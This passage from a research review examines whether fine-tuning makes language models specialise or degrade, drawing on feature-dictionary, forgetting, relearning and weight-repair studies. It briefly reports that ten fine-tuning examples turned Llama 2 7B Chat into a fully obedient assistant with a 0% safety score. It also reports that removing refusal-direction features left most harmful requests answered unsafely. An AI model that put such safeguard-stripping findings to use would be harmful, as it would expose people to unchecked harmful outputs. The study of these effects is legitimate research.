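| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

When nothing was removed, all the answers to harmful requests were safe. The chat model therefore depends on something these features represent. But the features chosen in the chat model also approximated the refusal direction more closely, which could explain much of their advantage. A fairer test would compare two approximations with the same cosine similarity to the refusal direction.

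Researchers can also test whether a model uses a feature by adding it, as Minder and colleagues did when they patched chat features into base activations. Removing and adding features can both give misleading results when a model has more than one way to do something. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on several image tasks and then either undid the changes to one component or kept only those changes. For charts, fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Undoing the MLP changes lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, which made those changes look unnecessary. Yet the MLP changes alone recovered 98.9% of the gain and the changes to attention weights alone recovered 80.8%, so either component could produce most of the gain without the other. A removal test with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use something.

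### Benchmarks and loss on general text

Benchmarks measure general ability more directly, but their average can hide large losses on individual benchmarks. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on seven tasks each and tested every fine-tuned model on nine benchmarks unrelated to its task. Of the 126 results, 55 improved by at least 3 percentage points, 30 got worse by at least that much, and 41 changed by less. Of the 14 fine-tuned models, 13 did drastically worse on at least one benchmark. Training one model on medical questions, for instance, badly damaged its mathematical reasoning.

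A benchmark also has to be large enough to detect a loss. If two models each answer a separate sample of 1,000 questions and get about 70% right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores is roughly ±4 percentage points. Giving both models the same questions narrows the interval. Researchers who claim that general ability is unchanged should therefore state in advance how large a drop would count as a loss.

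Loss on general text doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions or uses the expected answer format, both of which can change a benchmark score without any change in knowledge. But the average over all text can barely change when the model gets worse at a single subject. If 1% of the text is about chemistry and the loss there rises by 0.5 nats, the overall loss rises by only 0.005 nats. The researcher should report the loss by subject and check whether the subjects that got worse are the ones with less coherent features.

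### What changes first during training

Saved checkpoints show whether domain skill improves before general ability suffers. If it does, stopping earlier might give specialisation without the damage.

The most detailed study of this order is Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol could be written in several ways (six in the main experiment), then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these. They tracked three things:

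- **Production:** how often the model's own text used the deleted forms.
- **Representation:** whether a deleted form still produced nearly the same activation as a kept form with the same meaning.
- **Use in context:** how well the model predicted a kept form after a passage written in deleted forms.

The model soon stopped producing deleted forms. Its representations of those forms and its use of them in context stayed almost intact until it had trained for orders of magnitude longer, when both began to deteriorate at about the same time. A benchmark of how well the model produced those forms would have shown a total loss long before the model lost the information.

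Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise in the weight updates. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved by about ηt if the steps were in a consistent direction, and by about η√t if their directions were random. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. As predicted, tripling the learning rate in the experiments made the model stop producing old forms about three times sooner and made the representations decay about nine times sooner. A higher learning rate therefore shortens the period in which the model has adapted but hasn't yet lost anything.

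The representations decayed as before under a modified loss that no longer pushed down forms the model had already suppressed, so continued suppression wasn't the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the decay without slowing the initial adaptation.

A small transformer trained on English and French behaved similarly. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate only afterwards. Its predictions of English text following a French passage also worsened more slowly than its predictions of French. This last test would be easy to run on an ordinary language model. But in two larger code models, Luo and colleagues found the separation only in some cases, and most of their experiments fine-tuned models on a narrower part of the original data rather than on anything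 new.

Plotting general ability against domain skill makes runs easier to compare than plotting it against training steps. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, the number of steps before recall of old facts reached its lowest point varied by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was always nearly the same. A higher learning rate also made the temporary collapse in recall deeper.

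Two studies tracked SAE features across training checkpoints, but their results can't show whether the changes were harmful. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measured feature similarity every 400 training examples. At layer 22, between 59% and 81% of the final drop in similarity, depending on the task, occurred within the first 400 of 2,000 examples. But the paper measured similarity on the task's own text, so the early drop could equally reflect specialisation or damage.

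Du and colleagues found that the overlap between the features active before and during reinforcement learning fell gradually from 1.0 to 0.716, while the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. They describe the drop in overlap as a turnover of about 28%. If they calculated the overlap token by token, though, about 27 of the 32 active features stayed the same, a turnover of about 17%. They take the stable FVU as a sign that the dictionary hadn't deteriorated, but the dictionary left more than half of the variance unexplained from the start, and general features may have changed in that part.

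### How quickly a lost ability returns

If a small amount of general training restores an ability, the model probably still had most of what the ability requires. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

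To test whether the model still retained the knowledge, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the training, retrained each on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so retraining couldn't supply the test answers. Accuracy after retraining stayed near 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and was still 96% for the last one. This test required the whole answer to be right, while the one that had shown the collapse checked only the first token. They use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases like this, where a model retains the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

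The split matters because the retraining covered questions about roughly 50,000 people, enough to teach a model a great deal from scratch. For facts, the split rules out new learning as the explanation. It wouldn't for a skill such as arithmetic, because practice on one set of problems also helps with others. A skill needs a different control, such as giving the same retraining to a comparable model that never had the skill.

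Another result from the same study shows why. Ten training examples that recast Llama 2 7B Chat as a completely obedient assistant reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals of harmful requests then restored the score to about 99%. Ten examples probably could not replace the model's whole safety training, but they may have been enough to teach it to refuse, which is a simple behaviour. The score counted only how often the model resisted harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would do just as well. Giving the same ten refusals to a version of Llama without safety training, and also testing harmless requests, would show how much the earlier training had contributed.

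Luo and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because they retrained the same bilingual model at different stages. When they retrained it after it had stopped writing French but before its representations of French had begun to deteriorate, it recovered the language immediately. After the deterioration began, relearning was much slower. In this model, slower relearning therefore coincided with lost information, which supports using relearning speed as a test for degradation.

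### What a partial return to the old weights shows

Researchers can also restore an ability without any training by moving the weights part of the way back:

W = (1 − α) W_base + α W_ft

Abro and Tahir found that this interpolation repaired an average of 76.3% of the damage in their 30 worsened results and kept 97.5% of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. They also tried a more selective method, which splits the update to each weight matrix into its singular directions and keeps only the strongest. For a square matrix, these are the directions with singular values above about 2.86 times the median. This method repaired 80.9% of the damage and kept 97.3% of the task accuracy. The difference was larger for improvements on other benchmarks, where interpolation preserved 55.8% of the gains and the selective method preserved 73.1%.

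These repairs show that the model could learn the new skill without the damage. They are weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model still had the information, because restoring old weights can also restore information stored in them. The evidence is stronger when the repair restores less of the old weights. Palit and colleagues recovered most of the old facts by removing only one direction from each weight matrix's update. One direction can hardly carry a separate answer for each fact, since it adds the same output to every prompt and only the strength varies. They also checked that the edit hadn't simply returned the model to an earlier stage of training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones.

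The two repairs seem to contradict each other, since Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction and Abro and Tahir removed everything except the strongest. Both may be right, because a strong shared direction could hide old knowledge while the many weak directions contain the accumulated noise that Luo and colleagues blame for slow erosion. Nobody seems to have tried both repairs on the same model, which would directly test how much of the loss each problem explains.

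Other repairs also suggest that fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained Llama models to answer factual questions and found that training on 1,920 examples left accuracy up to 14 percentage points lower than training on 240. They could undo up to 90% of the parameter updates, starting with the largest, without harm. In one case, undoing 20% raised accuracy by 9.85 points.

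*HyperRepair* (2026) keeps the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the activations. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' general score and kept 99.5% of the domain score. This avoids the main objection to interpolation, which is that it brings back the old weights, but the added network might supply some of the recovered ability itself.

### Which tests the published comparisons ran

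The studies that examined features mostly didn't test whether general abilities survived, and those that tested survival mostly didn't examine features:

| Study | Tests it ran | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* | Similarity between two dictionaries | Repeated seeds, coherence scores, probes, benchmarks |
| *A Mechanistic Investigation* | Checkpoints, on task text | General text, probes, general benchmarks |
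| Galichin and colleagues | Three of the four combinations of model and text, removal | Checkpoints, probes, general benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Removal on maths, benchmarks in many subjects | A dictionary for the fine-tuned model |
| Filus and colleagues | Frozen dictionary, linear map, probes | Language models |
| Luo and colleagues | Checkpoints, probes, loss, relearning | Feature dictionaries |
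| Zheng and colleagues | Checkpoints, relearning | Feature dictionaries |
| Abro and Tahir | General benchmarks, partial return | Activations and features |

None of these studies compared coherence on both kinds of text before and after fine-tuning, so their results can't show which explanation accounts for a drop in coherence. However, a researcher can reach a conclusion without running every test.

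A drop in coherence scores counts as an artefact if it disappears with a better dictionary, a fairer choice of text or a better judge, and if general loss hasn't risen. The loss check is necessary because damage doesn't always lower coherence scores.

Specialisation requires a positive interaction that exceeds the noise between seeds, while general loss and probe accuracy stay within a margin set in advance. Removing the changed features should also harm the domain skill more than removing other equally active features.

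To conclude that a model has degraded, a researcher needs to show that the drop in feature coherence persists with matched dictionaries, and that general loss or benchmark scores got worse in the subjects where it occurred. A recovery test then shows whether the model is likely to regain the lost ability with little retraining. Without that test, the researcher can conclude that the model has lost an ability, but not that the information behind it is gone.

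Many fine-tuned models may show both specialisation and degradation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that training on worked reasoning repurposed features shared with the base model and suppressed others that only the base model had, while general performance fell severely. The paper identified both groups of features with a crosscoder, which can exaggerate how many features belong to only one model, so the suppressed features need a separate check.

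Showing that a model has both specialised and degraded requires at least the crossed design, loss or probes broken down by subject, and a short recovery run. Coherence should rise on domain text, while results on some general subjects should get worse and stay worse after the recovery run. The breakdown by subject is essential because an average could show no change if gains in some subjects cancelled losses in others.
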